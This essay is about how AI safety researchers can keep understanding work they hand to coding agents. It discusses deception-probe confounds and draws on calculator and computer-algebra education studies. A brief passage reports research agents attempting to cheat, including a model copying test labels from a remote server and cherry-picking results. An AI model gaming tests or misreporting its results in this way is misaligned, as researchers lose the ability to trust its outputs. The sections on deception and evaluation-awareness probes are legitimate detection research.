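# How to train AI safety researchers who understand what they delegate to models

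## What AI safety researchers delegate and what understanding it requires

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Evaluators design, run or interpret tests of what models can do or tend to do, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it lies when a lie would earn it a better score. Most of this work consists of experiments on language models, which involve a lot of code and plots. Researchers give a growing part of it to agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor. Delegation means giving a model a piece of work and using the result.

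Researchers who learned to do research before agents arrived save time by delegating. Newcomers, however, can produce a working experiment in their first week, complete with plots and a written summary, without ever learning how any of it was done. This matters because a developer may decide whether to release a model based partly on such an experiment, and someone has to be able to tell when it is wrong.

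### The steps of a project

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text, reveal when the model is deceiving someone. After choosing this question, the researcher designs the test by deciding which model to use, what counts as deception, which prompts should draw honest and deceptive answers, and what score would count as success. The researcher then writes code to put the prompts through the model, save the activations and train a detector on them. Running the code involves finding processors and restarting whatever crashes. Next, the researcher reads the scores and a good number of the model's answers. Finally, the researcher concludes how far anyone should rely on the detector.

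The research group Epoch AI divides the work of large AI companies in much the same way. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks under six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate). It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI admits, but the distinction between levels 3 and 4 is useful to anyone who trains researchers. At level 3, the model does large chunks of the task while the human makes the decisions and combines the pieces. At level 4, the model completes most of the task from a high-level request, and the human supervises, corrects and approves. A newcomer therefore still handles the pieces at level 3, but may only ever see the finished work at level 4.

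### What models do in late 2026

Models have taken over writing code more completely than any other step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company also reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled humans at executing well-specified experiments.

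Researchers are also increasingly delegating the running and monitoring of experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents into Epoch AI's categories. Code dominated in January. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown notably, while high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that, in figures OpenAI published in November, agents passed 79% of checks on training runs and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

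People still mostly handle the start and end of a project. Anthropic lists choosing problems and judging which results to trust among the remaining human strengths. At OpenAI, people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. But models are taking on more of the project. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents that worked on ten kinds of alignment failure in turn, searching the literature, proposing a method, training a model and testing it for each. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect benchmark score, though staff had set the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's September figure for AI research and development as a whole.

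All these numbers come from companies that sell the agents, and they describe AI research in general. Safety researchers outside these companies have left fewer records of what they delegate, but *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin et al., 2026) is unusually specific. The researchers used coding assistants to write individual scripts and functions, which at least one author then tested. An agent drafted and refined the test questions from human-written seeds, and another model filtered the answers. The first author then checked every remaining question, label and answer in a dataset of 8,916 answers. The researchers did not delegate the hypotheses, method or interpretation.

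Other researchers delegate more. Willison (2026) quotes Karel D'Oosterlinck, a researcher at OpenAI, on using the coding agent Codex for one-off experiments in unfamiliar parts of the codebase. Codex reads the relevant discussions, sets up the experiment and makes decisions about training settings that D'Oosterlinck "couldn't possibly make without much more effort". Those decisions are part of the experiment's design, even though the agent makes them while writing code. So a researcher can delegate some of the design while believing they have delegated only the coding.

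Delegation also changes whom newcomers talk to. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers brought their broken experiments. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. This probably matters little to experienced researchers, but beginners may lose the chance to have a colleague explain why their experiment broke.

### Five abilities

A person understands delegated work if they can specify the task, predict roughly what a correct result looks like, notice an error, find its cause, and say what the result does not show. This definition does not require that they could have done the work themselves.

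Some evidence suggests that abilities of this kind matter when people direct agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of those on how to do it. A model rated each user's expertise at the task from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for the others. The expertise and success ratings came from the same transcripts, so part of the link between them may be an artefact. Few of these users were safety researchers. Still, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate,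 which is encouraging for anyone planning a course of reasonable length.

Now take one small example. An agent reports that a linear probe detects deception with 97% accuracy. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal activations. For each answer the activations form a long list of numbers, x₁ to xₙ. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and calls the answer deceptive if the sum passes a threshold:

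w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t

Training adjusts the weights so that these verdicts match, as closely as possible, the "honest" and "deceptive" labels that someone has given the training examples.

To specify this task, a researcher has to define which responses to label "deceptive". For example, a model playing a flat-earther may tell the user that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues counted this as a lie because the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. If the researcher doesn't decide how to label such cases, the agent has to, and a different choice would result in a different probe.

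Predicting a result requires some idea of what scores are normal. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that deception probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the remaining 20% had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. (AUC, or AUROC, is the probability that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A score of 97% on held-out examples from the training dataset is therefore about what a researcher should expect. The same score on a kind of deception absent from the training data would be surprising, and a reason to look for a mistake.

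Simple arithmetic can reveal some errors. If a test set holds 970 honest answers and 30 deceptive ones, a probe that labels every answer honest is right 97% of the time and catches no deception. A person who knows this asks for the accuracy on each class. Other errors come from the agent's own conduct. Anthropic's August study used a model to read about 1,600 transcripts of research agents and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them. Claude was already known to copy test labels from a remote server and to cherry-pick results.

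### Whether prompt length explains the 97%

Finding out why a probe scores well is harder. Suppose a deception probe correctly classifies 97% of 500 honest answers and 97% of 500 deceptive ones. To make the model deceive, the agent put a role-play instruction before each question, and it added nothing to the honest prompts. Every deceptive prompt is therefore longer than the matching honest one, so the probe may be detecting prompt length rather than deception.

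The agent's report may look correct. To suspect a problem, a person must know how the agent produced the two sets of prompts. They must also know that training favours any feature that separates the labels, even one unrelated to deception, and that activations can carry information about a prompt's length. Finally, they must understand that the usual safeguard, testing the probe on examples it has not seen, doesn't help here because the unseen deceptive prompts are longer too.

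A quick check is to classify the prompts by length alone, without the activations. If that gets 95% right, the probe's 97% is no evidence that it detects deception, although that result does not prove that the probe relies on length either. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) reports this check for a probe meant to detect whether a model is facing a test or a real user. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone, so length could not account for the score.

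A stricter check is to equalize the lengths and measure again. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) started with test prompts that had a median length of 248 characters and user prompts that had a median of 113. She sorted the test prompts into 30 bins by length and drew an equal number of user prompts for each bin, which left 1,076 of each kind. *Rift* (2026), a study of deception in a small model, padded its shorter honest prompts with the filler word "Note:" until the token counts matched. Its measure, the effective rank of the activations, still separated lies from honest answers on all 20 facts, but the average gap shrank by about a quarter, so length accounted for only part of the gap. However, the lie prompts still contained a role-play instruction that the padded honest prompts lacked, so the check doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that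 the gap "is about deception".

That last point is an example of the fifth ability, saying what a result does not show. Nguyen and colleagues' probe outperformed length and similar baselines, which they took as a sign that it had learned meaningful features. Devbunova trained a probe on a smaller model, with lengths already matched, and it labelled 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests. It also labelled 94.5% of ordinary user requests as tests once she had rewritten them in a benchmark format such as multiple choice, because it had learned the layout. When she trained it on data where both labels appeared in both layouts, the false alarm rate fell to 7.2%.

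Deception probes have a similar weakness. von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the false answer obeyed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, and the exception gave inverted verdicts on other tests. The earlier probes had largely learned to recognise compliance with instructions. The team's own probe passed, but they expect it to fail on confounders that nobody has identified yet. If the 97% project's score holds up after length matching, it would show only that, in this model and on prompts of equal length, the probe separates plain answers from role-played false ones.

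### Kinds of skill and ways to lack them

Someone can know how to train a probe and still miss all this. Procedural skill is the ability to carry out a method correctly, which here means splitting the data, fitting the weights and computing the accuracy. Conceptual understanding is knowing why a method works, when it applies and how its parts relate, for instance why unseen examples from the same source share its flaws. Agents now carry out much of the procedure, and nobody has settled whether people can acquire the concepts without practicing it themselves. Researchers may learn to suspect prompt length most easily by building such a dataset and being misled by it, or a good lecture with three worked cases may teach them just as well.

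A researcher who trained probes for years, then delegated the job and can no longer debug one, has suffered deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A newcomer who delegated the job from the start never acquired the skill, which is called never-skilling. Comparing people with their own earlier scores can reveal deskilling. Newcomers have no earlier scores, so they have to be compared with other learners who did the work themselves. The remedies probably differ too, since occasional practice may restore a faded skill but not one the person never learned.

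Either is easy to confuse with losing track of the work. An employee quoted in Anthropic's June account described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The employee's skills may have faded, or the employee may still have them but not have followed what the agents were doing.

### Measuring what people have learned

Studies of learning usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. For example, one group of trainees might practise checking experiments by hand while another practises with a model. Both groups then take two tests marked out of 40, one without the model and one with it. On the unaided test, the hand group averages 26 and the model group 23, with a standard deviation of 6. Then d = (23 − 26) / 6 = −0.5, and if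 scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the hand group scores higher than about 69% of the model group. On the aided test, the model group has the higher average.

| Invented example | Hand group, mean | Model group, mean | Standard deviation | d for practice with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aided test | 31 | 34 | 5 | +0.6 |
| Unaided test | 26 | 23 | 6 | −0.5 |

Both results can be true of the same people. The aided test measures a person and a tool together, and those who practised with the tool have learned how to use it. The unaided test measures what the person has retained. A headline that AI "improves learning" or "harms learning" may depend only on which test the researchers gave. d also needs careful interpretation because it depends on how much scores vary within the group. The same three-point difference with a standard deviation of 3 would give a d of 1.

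Safety researchers will work with a model throughout their careers, but their score on an aided test is weak evidence of what they understand if the model can do the tasks well by itself. Their understanding matters when the model is wrong, so a fair test has to include such cases, for example seeded errors, which are mistakes the examiner places in the work on purpose.

### The question in two parts

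Which work must people do by hand to gain the five abilities, and when in their training should they do it? "By hand" means that no model carries out the step, though a trainee who writes the probe's training loop may still use an ordinary software library. The work required could differ by ability. Perhaps designing a dataset by hand teaches people to find causes, while typing the training loop teaches them little that they will need. Timing matters because a month of hand work at the start delays a newcomer's first real project, but the same month later may come after the newcomer has formed the habit of accepting results.

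For about half a century, mathematics teachers have argued about whether pupils who let a tool carry out a procedure will understand the idea behind it, and whether the tool should come before or after the method. The argument was first about calculators and then about computer algebra systems, software that manipulates formulas, for example to solve equations or integrate functions. Mathematics education has had time to run controlled experiments on these questions, which AI safety has not. Many of the experiments used separate tests for pupils who had the tool and pupils who did not. The comparison with AI agents is limited, mainly because calculators are wrong far less often. Still, mathematics classrooms are where researchers have most often tested whether people have to do something themselves to understand it.

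## Calculators in schools: what the controlled studies found

In 1974 the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics (NCTM) encouraged schools to use calculators, but few classrooms had one because a basic four-function model still cost nearly $50. Prices fell quickly, and *Using Calculators in Pre College Education* (1981) reports national survey data in which 75% of nine-year-olds and 85% of seventeen-year-olds owned a calculator or had one available. But in 1982 Suydam, a longtime reviewer of calculator research, found that fewer than 20% of elementary teachers and 36% of high school teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons, according to *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000).

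The arguments have changed little since. *Subtracting calculators from maths tests doesn't add up* (Stacey, 2014) summarises both sides. Supporters think calculators free pupils from routine calculation for more interesting problems, and opponents think young pupils come to depend on them. Because so many classes still worked without calculators, researchers could test both views by giving calculators to some classes, keeping them out of others, and comparing the results.

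### What the research reviews found

Dennis Roberts reviewed 34 of these studies in *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980). The students ranged from elementary school to college. In a typical study, one or more classes used calculators during lessons while a control group did not, and everyone took a test before and after. The calculator groups computed better, especially if they could also use calculators on the final test. Roberts found very little evidence that they understood the concepts better.

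Roberts also thought many of the studies were badly designed. Some researchers assigned students to groups poorly, some let the treatment leak into the control group, and some did not separate the calculator's effect from the teacher's. He considered it another defect that students often had no calculator in the final test, but those tests are the most useful for measuring what students had learned.

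*Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into average effect sizes. It covered 79 research reports on kindergarten to Grade 12, which yielded 529 effects on achievement and attitude. Average pupils who used calculators alongside traditional teaching got better at pencil-and-paper work, in both routine exercises and problem solving, in every grade except Grade 4, when American pupils are nine or ten. In that grade, sustained calculator use appeared to damage these skills. Hembree and his supervisor, Donald Dessart, published the results as an article in 1986.

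Ellington then repeated the exercise with 53 newer studies from between 1984 and June 2000. (Her 2003 article, which most people cite, covers 54.) On tests that allowed calculators, pupils of every grade and ability level did better than the control groups in problem solving and in what she called operational skills, which include computation and concepts. On tests without calculators, low-ability pupils in all grades and average high school pupils still did better than their controls, while average pupils up to Grade 8 and high-ability pupils of any age did about as well as theirs. Ellington found gains in problem solving on both kinds of test.

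A more recent review comes from Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, who wrote it for an English education charity. They based their conclusions mainly on the same two meta-analyses, and set out the effect sizes side by side:

| Review and skill | Studies | Calculator in the test? | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hembree and Dessart, calculation, main result | 57 | No | +0.14 |
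| Hembree and Dessart, Grade 4 | 7 | No | −0.15 |
| Hembree and Dessart, low attainers | 13 | No | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Ellington, computation | 14 | No | −0.02 |
| Ellington, operational skills | 19 | Yes | +0.32 |

These effects are small. On a test marked out of 40 with a standard deviation of 6, Hembree and Dessart's main result amounts to less than one mark, and so does the loss in Grade 4. Even the aided result amounts to about two marks.

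Ellington's unaided results also vary by skill. The effect was +0.17 for operational skills overall, but −0.02 for computation alone and −0.05 for concepts. The overall figure is higher than both of its parts, probably because many tests mix the two kinds of question, so different studies went into each figure. The safer reading is that calculators left unaided arithmetic about the same, so it would be wrong to tell a teacher that calculators improve it.

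In their 2018 review, Hodgen and colleagues rate the evidence as strong and conclude that calculators do not generally hinder arithmetic. The two meta-analyses, by Hembree and Ellington, agree, but they are not fully independent, because Dessart supervised both dissertations and Ellington followed Hembree's method. Ellington used a different set of studies, however, which matters more than the shared supervisor and method. Neither analysis includes a study from after 2002, about sixteen years before the review.

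### The exception in Grade 4

People have long cited the Grade 4 result in arguments about calculators, but it comes from only seven studies and could be a fluke. A reviewer who tests twelve grades separately, each at the usual 5% level, has a 46% chance of at least one false positive even if calculators make no difference in any grade.

In her update, Ellington reported no harm to average pupils from kindergarten to Grade 8, but averaging over those nine grades could hide a loss confined to one of them.

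Hodgen and colleagues describe an analysis of TIMSS 2007, an international test of mathematics and science, that offers some further support. In Grade 4, pupils scored lower in countries that left calculator use unrestricted than in countries that restricted or banned it. In Grade 8, pupils in unrestricted countries scored higher than those in countries with a ban. This is weak evidence of cause, because countries differ in many other ways, but it fits the idea that a calculator does most harm while pupils are still learning the operations it performs, and less once they use those operations for something else.

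Hembree and Dessart concluded that calculators "may not be appropriate for use at all times, in all places". This seems right. The finding is too weak to justify a rule about nine-year-olds, but it is a good reason to ask what pupils are learning when they pick up a calculator.

### Adding a calculator without removing the practice

Hembree found benefits from using calculators "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction", a condition that matters more than any of the effect sizes. Ellington likewise based her main results on classes that included calculators in traditional teaching. Most of her data compared groups whose lessons were equivalent apart from the calculator, and she put studies with special calculator-based teaching in a separate table.

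In these classrooms, a teacher covering long division, for example, still explained the method and worked examples on the board. Pupils still did divisions on paper, perhaps somewhat fewer than before, and used the calculator to check them or to do the arithmetic in word problems. At the end of term they could do long division about as well as pupils in a class without calculators, which is unsurprising because both groups had been taught the method and had practised it.

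The reviews show what happens when a school adds calculators to hand practice. They provide very little evidence about what happens when a school drops the practice because calculators have made it unnecessary, which is closer to the situation of a newcomer to AI safety who has never written a training loop because an agent writes them all. People who say that "calculators turned out fine" are usually using evidence about adding calculators to support a claim about dropping hand practice.

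A third option, between these two, is for teachers to redesign the course around the tool. The Calculator-Aware Number project (CAN) tried this in English primary schools. Teachers encouraged children to invent their own methods of mental calculation from an early age, explicitly taught them to break numbers into parts (for instance, 47 + 38 as 40 + 30 plus 7 + 8), and expected them to decide when a calculator was worth using. In ordinary schools nearby, pupils had daily "quickfire" mental arithmetic, which taught them to answer fast or give up, and teachers emphasised approved written methods.

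Ruthven compared pupils from the two kinds of school in 1998. According to Hodgen and colleagues, the pupils who had grown up with calculators understood arithmetic better and were more fluent in it. They also used calculators less often than the control group and worked in their heads more. This is probably the most encouraging result in the literature, although nobody can say how much of it was due to the calculators. A school that spent years teaching children to break numbers apart might have done just as well without them. The project does suggest that children can learn when to use a tool, provided somebody teaches them.

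### The critics' case

Critics of this research have good grounds to complain about its designs. One problem, which Roberts noticed, is that pupils in the control group may also use calculators. If most children have one at home, a control class that works without calculators at school may still use them for homework. If calculators really lower scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and half of the control pupils use them as much as the calculator group does, the control group's average falls by 0.15 and the study detects only half of the harm. Because this problem makes any effect look smaller, it weakens the literature's main finding, that calculators did no harm. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) adds that access at home probably depends on family income, which itself affects mathematics results.

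The two meta-analyses give fair grounds for doubting that calculators do large harm, but they do little to exclude small harms, or harms to particular pupils that an average conceals. They cover 133 studies between them, and about half of the studies Hembree and Dessart reviewed found no significant difference in achievement. Defenders can argue that flaws in assignment or teaching push results in both directions, so a large harm ought to have been visible in some of the studies.

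NCTM's *Calculator Use*, a summary of nearly 200 studies, makes the stronger claim that calculators in general do not contribute to "any negative outcomes" for skill or procedural proficiency and that they improve understanding. This is hard to reconcile with the Grade 4 result, and Roberts had found minimal support for conceptual gains in the earliest studies. The large number of studies does not help much if they share the same weaknesses. The NCTM had also been recommending calculators since 1974.

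Most of the studies in Ellington's 2003 article tested pupils immediately after the lessons. Too few tested them again later, or in another subject, to show whether the skills lasted or transferred. A pupil who practises with a calculator for ten weeks, after four years without one, has had little time to forget the earlier skills. CAN lasted far longer, and so did an Australian project whose pupils, according to Cambridge Mathematics, improved in their grasp of number, especially place value. But such projects are rare, and they changed how pupils were taught as well as giving them calculators.

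Some later work is less favourable. *When calculators lie* (LaCour, Cantú and Davis, 2019) cites several studies since 2004 that link heavier calculator use to weaker mathematical skill, among both schoolchildren and college students. These are associations, and the weak skills may have come first, because students who find arithmetic difficult have more reason to use a calculator. In an English research programme, pupils who used calculators on most days had lower attainment, but so did pupils who rarely used them, who should have done best if calculators simply weakened skills.

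The objection most relevant to training researchers concerns the difference between written and mental arithmetic. Hembree and Ellington's results without calculators are for pencil-and-paper skills. On a written test, a pupil who works out 7 × 8 by adding sevens gets the same mark as one who knows the answer. The difference matters later, when the multiplication is one small step in a longer problem and the first pupil loses track of the rest while adding.

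The National Mathematics Advisory Panel's *Final Report* (2008), a US presidential commission's review of more than 16,000 publications, treats automatic recall as part of proficiency. It holds that pupils need enough practice to develop this recall, and that conceptual understanding, fluent procedures and quick recall support one another. The Panel also warned that to the extent calculators impede automatic recall, "fluency in computation will be adversely affected" (reported in Learning Forward, 2009). This leaves open whether calculators do impede recall. The best counterevidence again comes from CAN, where pupils with calculators did more mental arithmetic than others. But their teachers had made mental methods central to the course, which teachers in the average classroom with calculators did not.

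### Working out an answer or reading it

Classroom comparisons last for weeks and involve everything that happens in a lesson, so they show little about why a calculator would help or hinder. Psychologists have isolated one possible reason, the generation effect, which is that people tend to remember information better if they produce it themselves than if they read it. A child who works out 6 × 7 produces the answer instead of reading it off a calculator.

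McNamara (1995), in *Effects of Prior Knowledge on the Generation Advantage*, compared two groups of elementary school children who were learning simple multiplication. One group computed the answers and the other read them from a calculator, with tests before and after the training. McNamara and Healy (1998), in *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*, reported an advantage for generating in both multiplication and learning invented words, so the effect is not limited to arithmetic. Not every experiment with calculators has found this advantage.

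Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz studied the question in a school in 2008. Third graders spent one class period on multiplication problems, either generating the answers or reading them from a calculator. The researchers then tested them on those problems and on others they had not studied. Among children who knew few multiplication facts at the start, those who generated answers scored higher. This advantage was smaller for children who already knew more.

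The researchers thought that the benefit of generating answers might extend to problems the children had never practised. This would happen if children learned methods they could reuse. A child who worked out 6 × 7 by adding 6 to 6 × 6 = 36 could use the same method for 6 × 8, while a child who had only memorised 42 would be no better at 6 × 8. Learning through working out answers would also explain why children with good prior knowledge gained less. They could already recall most of the answers, so they had little to work out in either condition.

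News reports slightly overstated the experiment's findings. Cavanagh (2008), in *Use of Calculators*, wrote that calculators had a negative effect on pupils who struggled with multiplication. Those pupils did worse than similar pupils who had generated the answers, but this does not mean that they knew less than before they used the calculator. In an article from Vanderbilt University (2008), Kmicikewycz said that calculators "can help kids who already have a strong foundation in basic skills". The experiment better supports Cavanagh's statement that the calculator made no difference for such pupils. These results came from a single lesson on one narrow skill.

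Ellington's finding that low-ability pupils with calculators did better than their controls on unaided tests appears to conflict with Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz's finding that using a calculator put children with little knowledge at a disadvantage. Both results could hold if the effect depends on the calculator's role. In the classrooms Ellington reviewed, pupils usually had a calculator in addition to normal practice. In the experiment by Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz, the calculator replaced practice for the length of a lesson, and the children who still needed that practice did worse. Ability and prior knowledge also differ, so this explanation is only plausible. A training programme could use its prediction that a tool does the most harm when it takes over the step people are currently learning.

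People can practice recall and still use a calculator on the same problem. LaCour and colleagues describe an experiment by Pyke and LeFevre (2011) in which people learned "alphabet arithmetic", where A + 2 = C. In one condition they had two seconds to try to recall the answer, too little time to compute it, before a calculator appeared. Pyke and LeFevre conclude in their title that calculator use "need not undermine" direct recall. A researcher who delegates a language model experiment to an agent can likewise attempt an answer first. Writing down the expected accuracy before opening the agent's report takes perhaps a minute.

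### Noticing a wrong answer

The studies described so far all measured whether people could do the arithmetic. LaCour and colleagues programmed an on-screen calculator to give some wrong answers and studied whether people noticed.

The researchers told undergraduates that they were helping to test a tutoring program. In the first study, half of the 240 participants received a calculator that added 15% to the answers to the third and fifth of six problems. The researchers counted students as suspicious if they entered the calculation again or typed the correct answer instead of the displayed one. Almost nobody re-entered anything when the calculator worked, so re-entry was a reasonably good sign of doubt. A second study, with 120 students at another university, raised the error to 120% and added two problems on which the calculator's answer broke a basic rule.

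| Problem | Correct answer | Displayed answer | Calculator users who showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 60 | 20 of 94 (21%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 648 | 8 of 109 (7%) |
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | 1,240 | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

At the end of the first study, the students could leave feedback on the program they were supposedly testing. Four of the 120 with a faulty calculator reported that something was wrong with it.

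Nearly all of these students could presumably have subtracted 1,942 from 1,994 on paper, but they didn't notice the error because they weren't checking. LaCour and colleagues cite earlier research in which students almost never estimated an answer before calculating and rarely examined it afterwards. Without checking, people notice an error only if the answer looks very odd. An answer of 60 doesn't, and neither would a probe accuracy of 97% where the correct figure was 85%.

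Two things made students more likely to notice errors. One was numeracy, which the researchers measured with 28 questions on topics such as risk, fractions, graphs and probability. In all three of their studies, students with higher scores were suspicious more often. These students were just as likely as others to use the calculator, so avoiding it does not explain how they caught errors.

Half of the students in the later studies also saw the subtraction in a concrete setting, as a question about the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942. An answer of 114 is absurd there. It is just as wrong with bare numbers, since two numbers between 1900 and 2000 can't be more than a hundred apart, but students were less likely to notice. When LaCour and colleagues compared their studies, the larger error made no significant difference by itself, but it helped when the problem also had a concrete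 setting. In the first study, where the calculator gave her age as 60 instead of 52, the setting made no difference. Students were more likely to notice a wrong answer when it was far from what they knew to be plausible in the real world.

Other measures failed. A four-second delay before the answer appeared, which might have given students time to estimate, had no effect. A third study offered high scorers a chance to win a $5 gift card. Its students scored higher on the numeracy questions than those in the earlier studies (d = 0.48), although some of that gap may reflect the different mix of universities. They were no more suspicious of the calculator, however. Apparently they put their extra effort into solving the problems and didn't think of a sum the calculator had already done as one of them. Students who had caught one error did not use the calculator any less on the next questions.

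One item in the later studies led students to wrong answers without any sabotage of the calculator. They had to simplify −5.25². By convention the square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is −27.5625. In the second study, 7 of 120 students got it right. Most typed 5.25 × 5.25, received the correct product, and then gave a positive answer because they believed that squaring removes the minus sign. Checking the keystrokes would not have revealed the error, because the students had misunderstood the question. A researcher who specifies the wrong labels for a dataset makes a similar mistake.

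### Learners who already have the basics

Most people who enter AI safety research can already program and know some statistics, so they are more like a high school pupil with a graphing calculator than a third grader who doesn't know 6 × 7. The findings for such pupils are fairly reassuring. High-ability pupils with calculators did as well on unaided tests as those without them, and children who knew their multiplication facts lost little by reading answers from a display. In TIMSS, pupils with unrestricted calculators were at a disadvantage in the lower grade but at an advantage in the higher one.

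In these studies, though, "the basics" means prior knowledge of the same skill being taught. Rittle-Johnson and Kmicikewycz measured knowledge of multiplication facts and then taught multiplication facts. A graduate who programs well but has never trained a probe has the basics of programming but is a beginner at training probes. If the pattern of their results holds here, this graduate could safely delegate the file handling but should be careful about delegating the design of the dataset. The experiment can't establish how much knowledge makes delegation safe, because the benefit of generating answers declined gradually as knowledge increased, and practice never became useless.

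Knowing basic arithmetic was also not enough to make LaCour's undergraduates check their answers. Students with higher numeracy scores were more likely to notice an error, but they may also have been more careful or more interested in mathematics, so teaching the others more arithmetic might not have made them more suspicious. To find out, a researcher would have to teach one group arithmetic by hand and another with a calculator, then give both groups a calculator that is sometimes wrong. The classroom researchers never gave their pupils a faulty calculator, and LaCour and colleagues did not control how their students had learned arithmetic.

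## Computer algebra: whether to learn a procedure before or after using the tool

A calculator takes over arithmetic, which most pupils have practised for years before they start algebra, but a computer algebra system can take over the procedures a course is meant to teach. A student could use one to do most of the routine exercises in a calculus course without learning any calculus. So teachers had to decide whether students still needed to learn the procedures and, if so, whether to teach them before or after introducing the tool.

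### Buchberger's principle

The Austrian mathematician Bruno Buchberger proposed an answer in *Should Students Learn Integration Rules?* (1990), which writers on mathematics teaching still cite. He divided the teaching of each area of mathematics into two phases. In the white-box phase, students study the theory completely and work through examples of the algorithm in detail. In the black-box phase, they use the software to solve problems from that area.

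Each topic has its own phases, so a student can be in the black-box phase for one topic and the white-box phase for the next. Buchberger called the principle recursive. A contributor to the mailing list MathGroup (2006) quoted what appears to be Buchberger's later explanation of the word, that a topic treated as a white box at one stage becomes a black box at a later stage and serves as a building block for new topics.

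Take a student who has finished differentiation and is starting on integration by parts. The product rule for derivatives is (uv)′ = u′v + uv′. Integrating both sides and rearranging gives

∫ u v′ dx = uv − ∫ u′ v dx

In the white-box phase, the student derives this rule and applies it by hand, for instance to ∫ x e²ˣ dx. Choosing u = x and v′ = e²ˣ gives u′ = 1 and v = ½e²ˣ, so the integral is ½x e²ˣ − ¼e²ˣ + C. The opposite choice, u = e²ˣ and v′ = x, leads to a harder integral containing x², and discovering this is a good part of learning the method. Differentiation is already a black box, so the student can use the software to differentiate the answer and confirm that the result is x e²ˣ.

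Some months later the class reaches differential equations, such as y′ = y(b − ay), which describes a population that grows until it runs short of room. The new skill is to see that everything containing y can go on one side:

∫ dy / (y(b − ay)) = ∫ dx

The integral on the left takes several lines of algebra by hand. A student who has already done similar integrals leaves it to the software and concentrates on separating the variables and interpreting what the solution means for the population.

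Learning the hand method in a white-box phase gives students a grasp of the problem and some ability to judge the answer. It does not require them to learn how the software works. Maasz, in *Black Boxes and Teaching Mathematics*, points out that there is no hope of every student learning everything that happens inside a computer algebra system, and asks why they should. The programs often find integrals by algorithms quite unlike the textbook ones.

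Buchberger's position lies between banning the tool and abandoning the procedure. In *My Two Favorite Pedagogical Principles by Two of my Favorite Mathematicians*, Doron Zeilberger describes two fellow mathematicians, George Andrews and Dick Askey, who would ban even calculators because they fear that students will lose their feel for numbers. According to Zeilberger, Buchberger agrees that they have a point, and the white-box phase is his answer to it. But a ban would make students keep carrying out a method by hand after they have mastered it, when they gain little from the repetition. Buchberger also rejects abandoning the procedure on the grounds that the machine does it faster and with fewer slips, because his principle requires students to learn how a procedure works before they use it as a black box.

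This is advice to teachers, not an experimental result, although some Austrian high schools later tried it out. It also combines the claim that students should carry out a procedure by hand at some point with the claim that they should do so before they use the tool, and the first could be true even if the second is false.

### Concepts first and procedures last

Two years before Buchberger's article, Heid (1988) tested the opposite order in *Resequencing Skills and Concepts in Applied Calculus*. Two classes, with a total of 39 college students, took a 15-week course in applied calculus. For the first 12 weeks they studied the concepts, while computer programs drew the graphs and did the routine manipulation of formulas. They practised the procedures themselves only in the last three weeks. A comparison class of 100 students practised the procedures throughout the course.

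Heid looked for patterns of understanding in class transcripts, interviews, field notes and test results. The 39 students understood the course concepts better than the comparison class. They did almost as well as that class on a final examination of routine skills.

Three weeks of practice achieved nearly as much as fifteen. Students may pick up the procedures faster once they know what a derivative is, or fifteen weeks may always have been far more than they needed. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the belief that people must become fluent in a procedure before they can understand the idea behind it. But everyone in the experiment did eventually practise by hand, so Heid's result is evidence for postponing the practice but not for dropping it.

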